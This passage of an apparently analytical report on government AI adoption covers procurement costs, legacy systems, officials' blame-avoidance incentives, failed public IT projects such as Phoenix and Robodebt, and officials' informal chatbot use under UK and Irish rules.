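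Charging by use also brings back the budget problem. OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. According to research firms Wilkinson cites, such charges are hard to predict (Gartner) and a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill (Forrester). In an invented example, an agency has 10,000 staff, of whom 500 use $400 worth of AI a month and the rest use $5 worth. The monthly bill is $247,500, and the 500 heavy users account for 81% of it. If another 500 people start using AI as heavily, the bill rises by 80%, to $445,000. A budget office that made its estimate 18 months earlier would have to find the extra money elsewhere or ration the tool. Rationing might not reduce deference to AI advice, since one recommendation on a major policy costs very little.

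GSA can also withdraw access quickly. In early 2026 the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. GSA removed the company from the catalogue and from USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several AI models, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The health department was among the agencies that confirmed they were complying. By October the department wanted to keep Claude running, and GSA was expanding its agreement with Anthropic. The purchasing rules stayed much the same throughout, so political decisions explain these changes better than procurement law does.

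Central buying also moves some of the checking away from the agencies that use the AI. GSA's staff run performance tests on the leading models to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that GSA started charging for USAi in 2026, and that a GSA official said the fee would spare agencies the work of buying and testing. One well-staffed office may test models better than forty small ones. But a general test can't establish whether a model gives sound advice on disability claims, and an agency that has never run its own tests will find it harder to judge that advice.

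Agencies sometimes get AI they didn't set out to buy, and rules that slow AI purchases have little effect on AI that arrives in an update to ordinary office software. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier included a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. GAO notes that agencies get new capabilities faster this way but may have no contract terms that deal with AI, such as terms covering a model that becomes less reliable over time.

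### Britain's missing route

The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, each a promise to work together on AI in the public sector. These did not make the products any easier to buy, as Hill (2026) points out in *Why we need a Scaling State*, which introduces a paper on AI in central government by the think tank Re:State, where Hill works. In October 2026 none of the three companies was on the main frameworks, the lists of approved suppliers through which the government buys almost all of its technology. American agencies had been able to order the same companies' models for a dollar or less since 2025.

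British officials can reach some of the leading models through other companies. Microsoft Copilot, for example, is built on OpenAI's models. Hill therefore overstates the obstacle when he says that a mid-sized department that wants to try one of the leading models "has nowhere to go". He also says that government developers can use the models through existing contracts with cloud companies, but that departments' purchasing staff don't know whether this is allowed, because buying one company's AI through another might count as a new procurement.

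Those staff also tend to expect a long competition, although Hill says the Procurement Act allows more flexible ones. Part of the British delay therefore seems to come more from uncertainty and habit than from law. Clear guidance and a new framework could remove much of that part of the delay, perhaps within months. Accenture, a consulting firm that sells technology services to governments, supported Re:State's paper and would benefit if departments bought more. But the lists of suppliers are public, so anyone can check the paper's central claim.

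### Systems from the 1960s

Connecting AI to an agency's records can take longer than buying it. Many agencies still depend on legacy systems, old computer systems that are costly, risky or hard to change. For GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors asked 24 large federal agencies for the three legacy systems they most needed to modernise. They received 69 and scored each on 16 attributes, including age, running costs and support from suppliers. The 11 worst-scoring systems were 23 to 60 years old and averaged about 41. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. The Treasury's two ran on assembly code and COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and fewer and fewer people can maintain either.

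Only three of the 11 systems had complete modernisation plans, which GAO defines as including milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system. Six had incomplete plans. The Department of Energy had no plan for its system, and neither did the Department of Defense, whose system was the 60-year-old one. The dates that agencies had set included 2030 for the Department of Transportation and 2031 for the Department of Agriculture.

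Past performance suggests that some of those dates will slip. In June 2019 GAO named ten systems in urgent need of modernisation, and by February 2025 agencies had finished three. At that rate the other seven would take about 13 more years, although agencies planned to complete four of them within the next few years. GAO asked for the worst systems, so these cases don't show how long an ordinary replacement takes. But they include systems that process taxes and support health care, where AI recommendations would affect a great many people.

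Progress is slow partly because agencies have little money left to replace old systems. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and agencies typically report that about 80% of it goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. That share includes modern systems, and any large organisation spends heavily on keeping its computers running.

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to help with this. By June 2025 the fund had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 projects, according to GAO's 2026 review. That is about $130 million a year over eight fiscal years, or roughly 0.1% of what the government spends on IT. Agencies expected 24 of the projects to save a total of $1.06 billion, and 11 of those had saved $13.5 million so far. GAO doesn't regard this as a failure, because agencies expect 98% of the savings in fiscal 2027 or later. But four of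 the six completed projects that were supposed to save money were not on track to do so, which is a better reason for doubt. Officials cited higher migration costs and dropped features, among other reasons. Agencies never expected savings from another 37 projects, which had other aims, such as better security.

Britain has similar trouble. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that legacy technology made up 28% of systems in central government departments in 2024, up from 26% in 2023. Departments don't measure this consistently, so the rise may not be real, but the figures don't show a rapid decline. In police forces and hospital trusts the share ranged from 10% to 70%. More than a quarter of the systems with the highest risk rating had no money set aside to fix them. In May 2026 Re:State warned that ageing software and scattered data could undermine the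 government's plans for AI, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public sector reform will stall without legacy IT overhaul* (2026).

The type of funding available to British departments can also make AI harder to pay for. The review found that departments can get capital funds, which pay for buildings and equipment, more easily than operating funds, which pay for subscriptions and staff. Operating funds made up less than half of central government's digital spending in the 2021 spending review, compared with 78% among comparable organisations. A department could therefore find it easier to build a large new system than to pay a monthly bill for an AI model. The Treasury could remove this obstacle at the next spending review if ministers chose to.

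### Whether AI can rewrite the old code

AI might remove the longest-lasting obstacle, old computer systems. A model can read a COBOL program, describe the rules in it and write a new program that follows them. Engineers then run both programs on the same records and investigate every difference. The task suits AI well because a computer can compare the results.

People still have to settle differences between the old and new programs. A pension system may contain an exception that someone added in 1987 and nobody wrote down elsewhere. If the new program leaves it out, the engineers have to find out whether the exception reflects the law or is an old mistake. A perfect translation of the Dutch student-grants software would still have applied the travel-expense rules incorrectly. Rare errors also add up. If a new system pays 5 million people each month and gets one payment in a thousand wrong,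 it makes 5,000 mistakes a month.

Several American agencies have shown interest in using AI to modernize old code. The Social Security Administration planned to use it to help upgrade its COBOL code and expected the work to take three years and cost about $1 billion, according to an unnamed source cited in Insurance Journal (2025). The same story describes a team that had recently used such tools to speed up work on a European government agency's pension system. In February 2026 the AI company Cognition launched a product for moving agencies' outdated systems to modern languages. The Army, the Navy and the Treasury already used Cognition's software, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Coder ‘Devin’ Aims to Modernize Government Systems* (2026). None of these accounts includes the figures needed to judge the results, such as how many old systems an agency has switched off or how many errors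 engineers found in the new code.

There are also signs that AI could prolong the use of old systems. In a letter, the Democratic members of Congress Moore and DelBene described a Treasury briefing in May 2025 at which congressional staff heard that the tax service was abandoning its effort to modernise its source code and would maintain the old systems instead. Employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said they were excited about using AI to handle the old technology. Moore and DelBene questioned whether AI could convert such code reliably. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so those doubts may be out of date, but the tax service's reported choice is still relevant because an agency has less reason to replace COBOL if AI makes it easier to maintain.

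Agencies can retire these systems. In April 2026 the health department announced that it had replaced a COBOL payroll system with a cloud-based one, despite limited documentation and rules that had built up over decades, according to GPA's *HHS’s legacy COBOL payroll system replaced* (2026). The department described the project as a coordinated effort across several agencies, so it involved more than writing code. If writing code takes a third of the work, as Narayanan estimated for software in general, a six-year replacement would still take four years even if AI wrote the code instantly. AI may also shorten other parts of the work by documenting old rules and generating tests, but it can't settle disagreements between agencies, such as whose format for dates of birth to use.

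Agencies may not need to replace their old systems for some purposes. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a British benefit for older people on low incomes, but caseworkers then have to retype the information into several legacy systems. An AI agent that could operate those systems' screens would need no new database, though it would inherit the systems' faults, and an agency would have to trust it with the same access as a caseworker. If this works, old computers will delay AI adoption for much less time than GAO's dates suggest.

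### Payments need the old systems and memos don't

The disability agency can't use its AI system properly until it is connected to the agency's old computers. The AI has to read the claimant's record to recommend a decision. Once an official agrees, someone has to enter the decision, start the payment and keep a record in case the claimant appeals. If the link to the payment system isn't ready, the agency can run a pilot on copied files, but it can't change how it handles most claims. Old systems could delay AI recommendations in such an agency by years.

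A ministry can get AI advice on whether to cut the fuel subsidy without a lengthy procurement, a new budget or changes to its old computer systems. An economist can give a chatbot a published price series, a spreadsheet and a description of the options, and have a recommendation the same afternoon. The ministry's payment system becomes relevant only if the minister later decides to compensate poor households. Security rules might keep the economist from uploading confidential tax records, but she could still get less precise advice without them.

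Old computers therefore delay AI most in work that earlier software had already begun to automate, such as calculating taxes and grants. Some of that work, including many disability claims, still needs judgment, and there the delay keeps people making the decisions for longer. Bovens and Zouridis thought software would not take over the weighing of competing interests, but most of that weighing happens in documents and meetings. Technically, an agency that can use the GSA catalogue now needs little more than a login to get AI advice on those decisions.

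## Risk aversion, career incentives and failed IT projects

Getting a login is easy, but in most agencies an official still has to approve the tool in her own name. If it goes wrong, an auditor or a journalist may ask who approved it, while hardly anyone asks who turned down a tool that would have worked. Managers in private firms have similar worries, but a firm can pay a large bonus for a gamble that succeeds, which civil service pay scales rarely allow.

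### Why an official might refuse a tool that would probably work

Suppose an official gains b if a new AI tool works, perhaps in praise from her director, and loses c if it fails, perhaps through a hostile inquiry and a missed promotion. If p is the chance that the tool works, adopting it benefits her only if

p × b > (1 − p) × c

Rearranging this gives the chance of success that the tool has to exceed:

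p > c / (b + c)

Suppose an official gains b = 1 if a tool works and loses c = 5 if it fails. She comes out ahead on average only if the tool's chance of working is above 5/6, or about 83%. A tool with an 80% chance falls just short, because her expected gain is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and her expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1. But if success were worth £10 million to taxpayers and failure lost them £10 million, the same tool would be worth £6 million to them on average, and they would miss out on that if she refused it.

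The official in this invented example refuses the tool because failure would hurt her five times as much as success would help her. A bolder person in the same job would have the same reason to refuse. She may also care about the service itself. If that raised b to 2, the threshold would fall to 71% and she would adopt the tool.

### How the same incentive could protect AI advice

Fear of blame encourages officials to stick with their normal practice. Finance ministries now normally rely on their own economists, so the 83% threshold keeps AI out. Once following the AI system's advice becomes normal, the official who departs from it is the one who risks personal blame.

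Suppose an economist thinks the AI system's recommendation on the fuel subsidy is wrong. If she overrides it and is mistaken, she loses about five times as much as she would gain by being right, and the rejected recommendation is on file for everyone to read. If nothing happens to officials who follow bad AI advice, she will override the recommendation only when she is more than 83% sure it is wrong. If she is 80% sure, she will let it through even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

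Shulman made a similar point about political leaders, and the legal scholar Harry Surden has made it about judges who see a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The argument depends on the advice giving cover to those who follow it. To see how much the cover matters, let d be what an official loses by following advice that turns out to be wrong. She should now override the advice when her confidence that it is wrong exceeds

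c / (b + c + d)

With b = 1 and c = 5 as before, the threshold is 83% if d is 0, 71% if d is 1, and 45% if d is 5. Officials who expect as much blame for following bad advice as for rejecting good advice therefore have no selfish reason to defer.

### Who gets the blame

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much an algorithm protects officials from public blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this directly by asking 2,765 Americans to read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison.

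People blamed the judge about 9% more for agreeing with the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6% more for disagreeing with it. These differences were small and did not reappear in a second study. Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame in either study. Some people blamed a judge who agreed with it more because they thought he had failed to use his own judgment. In the model's terms, d was about as large as c.

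The same research suggests that the result might not hold everywhere. People who trusted experts more were harsher on a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice, but most of the sample did not trust experts enough for this to matter. If trust in AI advice grows, overriding it could become riskier. The study also measured what strangers thought of a judge, whereas an official's career usually depends more on what her director, the auditors and perhaps a minister think.

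Medical cases give more support to the reversal. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Each participant saw one of five versions, four of which involved AI. Garris (2025) reports in *Fault Lines* that they considered the radiologist more culpable if AI had found what the radiologist missed. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were also less likely to find a radiologist liable for an error if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if they had disagreed.

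*The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* also found that people held a decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, although a human adviser reduced responsibility by about as much. It used scenarios from courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare in which the outcome suggested bias. If AI protects officials from blame no more than a human adviser does, it adds little to an incentive they already have. But AI could provide that protection in every case, at any hour, and few officials have a human adviser who can do that.

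Officials may also follow an algorithm's advice to protect themselves from blame, even if the public wouldn't excuse them for it. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for releasing the wrong person if the algorithm had recommended leniency. The judges may also have found the recommendation informative, and the bail figures can't show which motive mattered more.

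Penn State also reports that jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who disagreed with the AI if they knew how often the AI made mistakes. A ministry could try a similar remedy by publishing the record of its AI forecasts, so that an economist who rejects one can point to the months in which similar forecasts were wrong. This would work only for the parts of the advice that are forecasts.

### Whether public employees are more cautious

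People who dislike risk may choose government jobs for their security, in which case some of the caution would come from the staff themselves as well as from their incentives. The best-known test of this used the rewards that a Dutch research organisation offered in 2000 to people who completed a survey. They could choose a gift certificate, a lottery ticket or a donation to charity, each worth 25 guilders (about 11 euros). *Public Sector Employees* (Buurman, Delfgaauw and colleagues, 2012) compared the choices of 2,662 employees and found that 48% of private employees chose the lottery ticket, compared with 35% of public employees.

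Part of this gap came from differences between the two workforces. For example, women were less likely to choose the ticket, and they made up 42% of the public employees but only 18% of the private ones. After the researchers adjusted for sex, education, income and other characteristics, a gap of 6.6 percentage points remained, though the sectors still overlapped a great deal. The public employees included teachers and hospital staff as well as officials. Some people may also refuse a lottery ticket because they disapprove of gambling, and a choice about an 11-euro prize is weak evidence of how somebody would treat a project that risks public money and her own reputation.

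Managers' willingness to take risks seems to depend more on their particular organisation than on whether it is public or private. In *Risk Culture in Public and Private Organizations*, Bozeman and Kingsley (1998) asked managers whether their colleagues and superiors took risks and encouraged others to do so. The answers varied widely between organisations, but sector explained little of the variation. Managers reported less risk-taking where there was more red tape, where promotion depended only weakly on performance, and where elected officials were closely involved. They reported more where top managers trusted their staff and the organisation had a clear mission.

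The blame model could explain several of these results. A weak link between performance and promotion lowers b, and a politician who wants somebody to answer for a failure raises c. Both conditions are probably more common in government, so the average agency could be more cautious than the average firm even if its staff were no different. *Organizational Risk Aversion* (Chen and Bozeman, 2012) found that managers perceived more risk aversion in public organisations than in non-profit ones, but this does not show that public organisations are more risk-averse than firms.

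More direct evidence of blame avoidance comes from Germany. For *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive. The average was 2.5. Four out of five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said that half or more were defensive.

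These figures may be too low, since people don't like to admit such things and superiors who feared the results may not have forwarded the invitation. But the survey included no private firms, so it can't show that officials are more defensive than other managers.

About 35% of the managers' own examples concerned avoiding conflict, such as keeping a senior colleague who was damaging the team, and 19% concerned giving in to pressure from superiors. The examples had little to do with technology or the law. Managers whose work was directly subject to political influence reported no more defensive decisions than the others. Managers reported fewer in teams that treated mistakes as something to learn from than in teams that looked for a culprit, though this was a correlation. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) later tested for a causal effect with a scenario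 given to 315 managers at a large organisation. Defensive decisions increased when managers felt unsafe admitting mistakes, unless their leader seemed authentic.

Defensive managers aren't always slow to act. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who bought assets they thought overvalued because everybody else was buying. They also describe managers who have already made up their minds but hire consultants to take the blame if things go wrong. A ministry could use an AI system in the same way. Its officials would appear to defer to the AI's advice, but they would have sought it to support a decision they had already made. People would still be making the decisions, at least until somebody relied on the advice in earnest.

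### Supervisors and political cover

If incentives cause much of the caution, a change of boss could reduce it quickly. Several federal technologists who had successfully expanded a pilot told Brookings it mattered that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. Orders from the White House also gave technologists cover under both Biden and Trump. These are the recollections of people whose projects mostly worked, so they can't show how many others had supportive supervisors and still failed.

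In the model, cover lowers c. If a White House order reduces c from 5 to 1, the threshold falls from 83% to 50%, and the official adopts the tool that has an 80% chance of working. Too much cover would lead her to adopt tools that will probably fail. With c at 0.25, the threshold is 20%, because hardly any of the loss would fall on her.

An order to adopt AI can also reduce the benefit of success to officials. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that the Department of Government Efficiency made adoption harder by presenting AI as a way to cut the workforce. If an official expects a successful tool to eliminate her team, the benefit b is negative, and even certain success would not persuade her to adopt it. The commentary recommends rewarding responsible risk-taking and presenting AI as a way to improve services.

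Caution that depends on who is in charge may not be a stable limit on AI use. It could disappear long before an agency replaces its old computers. A new supervisor can arrive within a month, and a new president can reverse an order, as the rapid removal and return of Anthropic's tools showed.

### How often IT projects go badly wrong

An official's caution also depends on how likely she thinks failure is. Most public IT projects avoid disaster. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) analysed 1,355 of them, with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project came in on budget and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% overran their budgets by more than a quarter, and a typical project in that group cost 130% more than expected.

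*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from firms and half from US government agencies. The median project cost about what was estimated, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8 because a small number of projects ran far over budget.

Those extreme cases follow a power law, a pattern in which very large values are much more common than a bell curve would allow. For projects that cost more than twice their budget, the fitted curve implies that the chance of going on to cost at least k times as much again is

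k^(−1.3)

For k = 2 this is about 0.41, so a project that has reached twice its budget has about a 41% chance of reaching four times its budget, and one that has reached four times has the same chance of reaching eight. About one in eight projects that reach twice their budget would reach ten times. Beyond ten times, actual overruns were even worse than the curve predicts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one can force changes in many others.

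Public projects look much worse on some measures and hardly worse on others:

| Flyvbjerg and colleagues, projects completed 2002–2014 | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimated cost | $1.7 million | $0.4 million |
| Actual cost ÷ estimated cost, median | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Actual cost ÷ estimated cost, mean | 2.1 | 1.4 |

On average, public projects cost 110% more than planned and private ones 40% more. This is close to the claim in McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects* that public overruns are nearly three times as large. The article also reports that more than 80% of public projects finished late, compared with half of private ones. However, averages are unreliable when a few extreme cases dominate them, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the power-law curves for US government projects and firms' projects.

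The comparison probably also makes firms look better than they are. American agencies had to release their data under freedom of information law, whereas only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part, and firms with embarrassing records had good reason to refuse. The data also exclude projects that either sector abandoned. The worst overrun was on a private project, a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

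Project length may explain much of the remaining gap. McKinsey's *Mitigating risk in IT megaprojects* reports that public projects were six times as likely to overrun as comparable private ones, and attributes this to how long they take. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost overrun. These findings are a good reason to be careful about a six-year project to rebuild a benefits system around AI, but a much weaker reason to refuse a subscription that an agency can cancel next month. An official who remembers a past disaster may still treat the two alike.

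### Three failures

In 2002 the British government launched the NHS National Programme for IT to give every patient in England an electronic record. Officials quickly signed a few very large regional contracts, before agreeing with doctors and hospitals on what the systems should do. Hospitals then resisted software that didn't suit them, and two of the four main suppliers had left by 2008. In 2011 the government announced that it would dismantle the programme. By 2013 the programme's forecast cost was £9.8 billion, excluding some of the remaining bills. Parts of it worked, including a national network and the digital storage of X-rays.

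Canada introduced its Phoenix system in 2016 to pay about 290,000 federal employees. The government had approved C$310 million in 2009 for Phoenix and a new central pay office. When IBM, the contractor, said the system would cost far more to build than planned, the government executives in charge removed functions from it and later cancelled the pilot. Departments also cut about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs before anyone knew whether the software worked. Phoenix underpaid some employees, overpaid others and did not pay some at all, and the government has since spent billions of dollars on the consequences. The auditor general criticised a culture in which officials feared mistakes and had become less able to tell their superiors hard truths. In such a culture, fear of blame can make officials more reckless about launching a system, because those who ask for a delay get into trouble.

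Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler technology. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid benefit recipients by averaging their yearly income from tax records over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no income. The calculation would assign her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing, and make it look as if she had lied. She might then receive a bill unless she could produce old payslips to prove otherwise.

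Before automation, officials investigated such discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for records. Automation increased the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, and left much of the checking to the people who received the letters. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful without new legislation. The government abandoned the method in 2019 and later agreed to repay or cancel about A$1.8 billion of debts affecting more than 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

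Robodebt weakens the idea that governments will hand over judgment only once AI gives better advice than their officials. Its income averaging was worse than the work it replaced, but it was cheap and promised large savings. Its mistakes fell on people who could not easily fight back, so those who approved it had little to lose. A government under pressure to save money can stop exercising judgment once it has a calculation that it can apply to everyone, even if that calculation is worse than its officials' work.

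### What governments learn from failure

Failed projects do not seem to teach governments lasting caution. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe an earlier British project to change how 17 million people collected their benefits at post offices, under a £1 billion contract signed in 1996. The government abandoned it in May 1999, when it was three years late, and launched the much larger NHS programme only three years later. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found no significant change in the size of overruns across the 13 years of projects they studied, though their sample included firms as well as agencies.

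Governments seem to learn not to repeat the exact arrangement that failed. After the NHS programme, hospitals regained more freedom to choose their own systems. But in 2023 NHS England awarded a contract worth up to £330 million to a group led by the American company Palantir, for software that connects data across hospitals. Canada tested a commercial payroll product from Dayforce as a replacement for Phoenix. In both cases the government responded to a bad experience with one supplier by looking for another, which is reasonable if it lacks the staff to build the system itself.

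An established supplier can also protect an official from blame, much as a consulting firm does. If a famous company's product fails, she can say that everybody uses it, whereas people would ask why she chose an unknown company. This could make cautious agencies more dependent on a few large AI companies. The protection doesn't always work, though, and Canada's auditor general put most of the blame for Phoenix on the executives in charge, not on IBM. Ready-made products don't guarantee success either. In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's data, about a quarter of standard software projects had extreme overruns, compared with 18% of custom software projects.

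These few cases suggest, but don't prove, that failure more often changes what governments buy, and from whom, than stops them from buying. Robodebt might have a more lasting effect because it raised a legal question as well as a financial one. The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and the government began consulting on legislation in 2024. A law requiring an official to examine the evidence before raising any debt could limit deference even after the people who lived through the scandal retire or move to other jobs.

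Fear of being blamed for a failed project has much less influence on an official who only asks a chatbot for advice, because she signs no contract, launches no system and asks nobody for approval. She gets the credit if the advice improves her paper, and if the advice is bad, she may have to answer for the mistake but probably not for having adopted AI.

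## How AI advice reaches officials before their institutions adopt it

An economist in the finance ministry has until Monday to draft a memo on the fuel subsidy. On Friday evening she describes the problem to a chatbot on her own phone, leaving out anything confidential, and it recommends two cuts over eighteen months. She finds the reasoning persuasive and builds her draft around it, in her own words. Her head of division tightens the argument and adds two alternatives, a single large cut and no cut at all. A senior official shortens the memo to one page and keeps the two cuts as the recommendation. The minister, who has ten minutes to read it, agrees.

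The ministry didn't buy or approve anything, so it never faced the obstacles that would delay a purchase. The only record of the AI's part is in the economist's personal chatbot account. Three people after her used some judgment, but they all started from a memo built around the chatbot's answer. Caveats can also be lost as the advice is passed up. If the chatbot warned that its advice held only while oil stayed below $90 a barrel, the senior official might cut the warning to save space. And if the minister asked a chatbot to check the recommendation, she might well get much the same answer and mistake it for an independent opinion.

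This example is invented, but ministers do consult chatbots. Western People's *Donohoe used AI to ‘double-check’ Irish debt figures ahead of speech* quotes Paschal Donohoe, then an Irish minister, describing how he used an AI app on his phone to check figures for Ireland's past and future debt. He forgot to mention Ireland, so the app gave him figures for the whole world, and he had to ask again. He already had the Irish figures, which made a wrong answer easy to spot. A minister without figures to compare would depend more on the app.

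### How many officials use tools their departments have not supplied

In 2025 the think tank Re:State asked 1,265 British civil servants whether they used AI in their work. Hill reports that 30% said yes, and that 59% of those used tools their department had not given them, at least some of the time. That is about 18% of the whole sample (0.30 × 0.59).

The 59% comes from about 380 people, so even with a random sample, chance alone could put it off by 5 percentage points in either direction. Some officials may have hidden their use because they had broken a rule. Others may have used a public chatbot with their employer's permission, which would not count as unapproved use. The published figures also don't separate officials who had a chatbot correct their spelling from those who asked it which tax to raise.

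Employers may not be able to supply the missing detail. Hill says that the first chief AI officer at HMRC, Britain's tax authority, admitted he couldn't track what his own department was using.

Departments have since given approved tools to more of their staff, which has probably reduced unapproved use. Northern Ireland's infrastructure minister, answering a question from Assembly member McGlone (2026) in *AQW 45093/22-27*, said the department had made Microsoft's Copilot Chat available to all staff and a more advanced version to 109 people. The minister added that Google and Bing now have AI features built in. An official who searches for "effects of ending fuel subsidies" may therefore get an AI-written answer without choosing to use AI, and a ban on chatbots would not prevent this.

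### What approval controls

On paper, British ministers, their political advisers and officials may use only the generative AI tools that their department has approved, according to a June answer by the technology minister, Ian Murray, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026). They may not use the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok for official business unless the department has specifically approved them. The culture department allows a secure version of Gemini "for all official duties".

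Approval of this kind mainly keeps government information secure and out of the training of public models. It doesn't determine how much weight an official gives to a model's answer. If the finance ministry approved the same model that the economist has on her phone, she could ask the same question at her desk and include confidential figures, which would probably get her a more useful recommendation. Even if a department buys an assistant to write up meetings, its staff can also ask it for policy advice.

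In the spring of 2026, members of parliament asked several departments whether they had used AI to help draft legislation or policy over the previous year. The Ministry of Defence answered that officials may use approved tools for both and remain responsible for the result (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). The Northern Ireland Office, the British government's department for the region, uses AI mostly to check and criticise drafts of legislation. Its rules require a person to check all use of AI, including in policy development, and forbid AI from making final decisions that affect people (Parallel Parliament, *Northern Ireland Office*, 2026). The technology department replied that officials use tools such as Copilot across their work and that ministers had not used AI to draft legislation or policy (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*,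 2026). That reply leaves open whether officials had drafted policy with AI for those ministers to approve.

In Belfast, the department that serves the First Minister and deputy First Minister has used AI for research and for drafting briefing material, according to its reply to *AQW 44967/22-27* (McGlone, 2026). Most advice reaches a minister through briefings. A rule that reserves the final decision for a person would have made no difference in the economist's case, because the minister made the final decision.

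### Why so little of this leaves a record

The British government does not know how much of its policy work involves AI. In February, Murray told parliament that there is no single mandatory system for counting every AI tool in use across departments (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The same month, Baroness Smith of Basildon, the government's leader in the House of Lords, said the government collects no data on how many answers to written parliamentary questions officials research or draft with AI (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026). Thomas reported that the Ministry of Defence admitted in November that it doesn't centrally track AI in policy documents. Five months earlier, in the letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the ministry's leaders had told staff to "think differently, and go faster" with AI.

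Britain has a mandatory register for some AI systems, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Murray explained that the government enforces it through spending controls, which require a team seeking money for a tool covered by the standard to promise to publish a record of it first. This is a sensible way to catch a new system for sorting benefit claims. But an official who asks a question of a free chatbot, or of an assistant her department already pays for, doesn't request any money, so nothing prompts her to record the question.

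Central tracking may also be the wrong remedy. A log of every question officials asked a chatbot would be enormous, and staff who knew that managers could read it might go back to using chatbots on their phones. Ireland's enterprise department has tried something simpler. eolas Magazine's *Government survey* reports that, by May 2025, the department kept no record of what individual staff used AI for. But staff who used generative AI on a document that needed approval had to tell the approver that they had used it and had checked the sources.

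Under that rule, the economist's head of division would have known to ask what she had thought before she consulted the chatbot. But the rule relies on officials being honest about their use of AI, which is harder where the tool is banned, because an official who discloses that she used a chatbot on her own phone is admitting that she broke the rules. A strict ban could therefore leave senior officials knowing less about where their advice comes from.

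### Ireland's ban on AI-written answers

Irish departments said in August 2026 that civil servants could use certain AI tools but were still forbidden to use them to generate answers to members of parliament or the press, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). Britain's Ministry of Defence, by contrast, had said in May 2025 that officials could use approved tools when preparing answers to parliamentary questions (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2025). Both governments answer to elected parliaments, so the work itself does not require a ban.

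The Irish limit goes back at least to June 2023, when the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised departments to block generative AI by default. According to NCSC's *Cyber Security Guidance on Generative AI for Public Sector Bodies* (2023), staff should not use AI to answer parliamentary questions or rely on it to "directly create, design or draft Government policy". In a written answer in February 2025, finance minister Donohoe said that his department followed this guidance and used no AI tools. His answer concerned the department's tools, so it would have been accurate even if he had an AI app on his phone.

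The broader restriction has since weakened. The NCSC now lists the 2023 document as deprecated. Its replacement, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), is advisory and is meant to "enable innovation rather than constrain it". Separate guidelines for the Irish public service allow AI-written first drafts of official reports, according to The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports*. The ban on AI-written answers has outlasted the document that recommended it, which is some evidence that a narrow limit can last longer than a general one.

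The ban limits what officials can write with AI, but they can still take its advice. An Irish official could ask a chatbot how the government should defend its housing policy, read the reply and type her own version, and nobody could tell from the text. The ban also applies only to what a department tells parliament, not to its other work. McNally (2026) reports in *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status* that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, warned of a real risk of harm to vulnerable people from the department's use of AI in managing applicants' immigration status. Around the same time, the justice minister said that his department did not use generative AI for parliamentary answers.

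### Britain's short-lived advice to use less AI

In late September 2026 the British government published guidance urging civil servants to use AI only when they needed to. It advised them to consider whether a spreadsheet or a search engine would do, to write fewer and shorter prompts, and to choose lighter models. It also told them there was no need to thank a chatbot, which drew press attention. About a week later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that he had ordered changes because the text didn't reflect the government's ambition to expand AI use, according to *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026).

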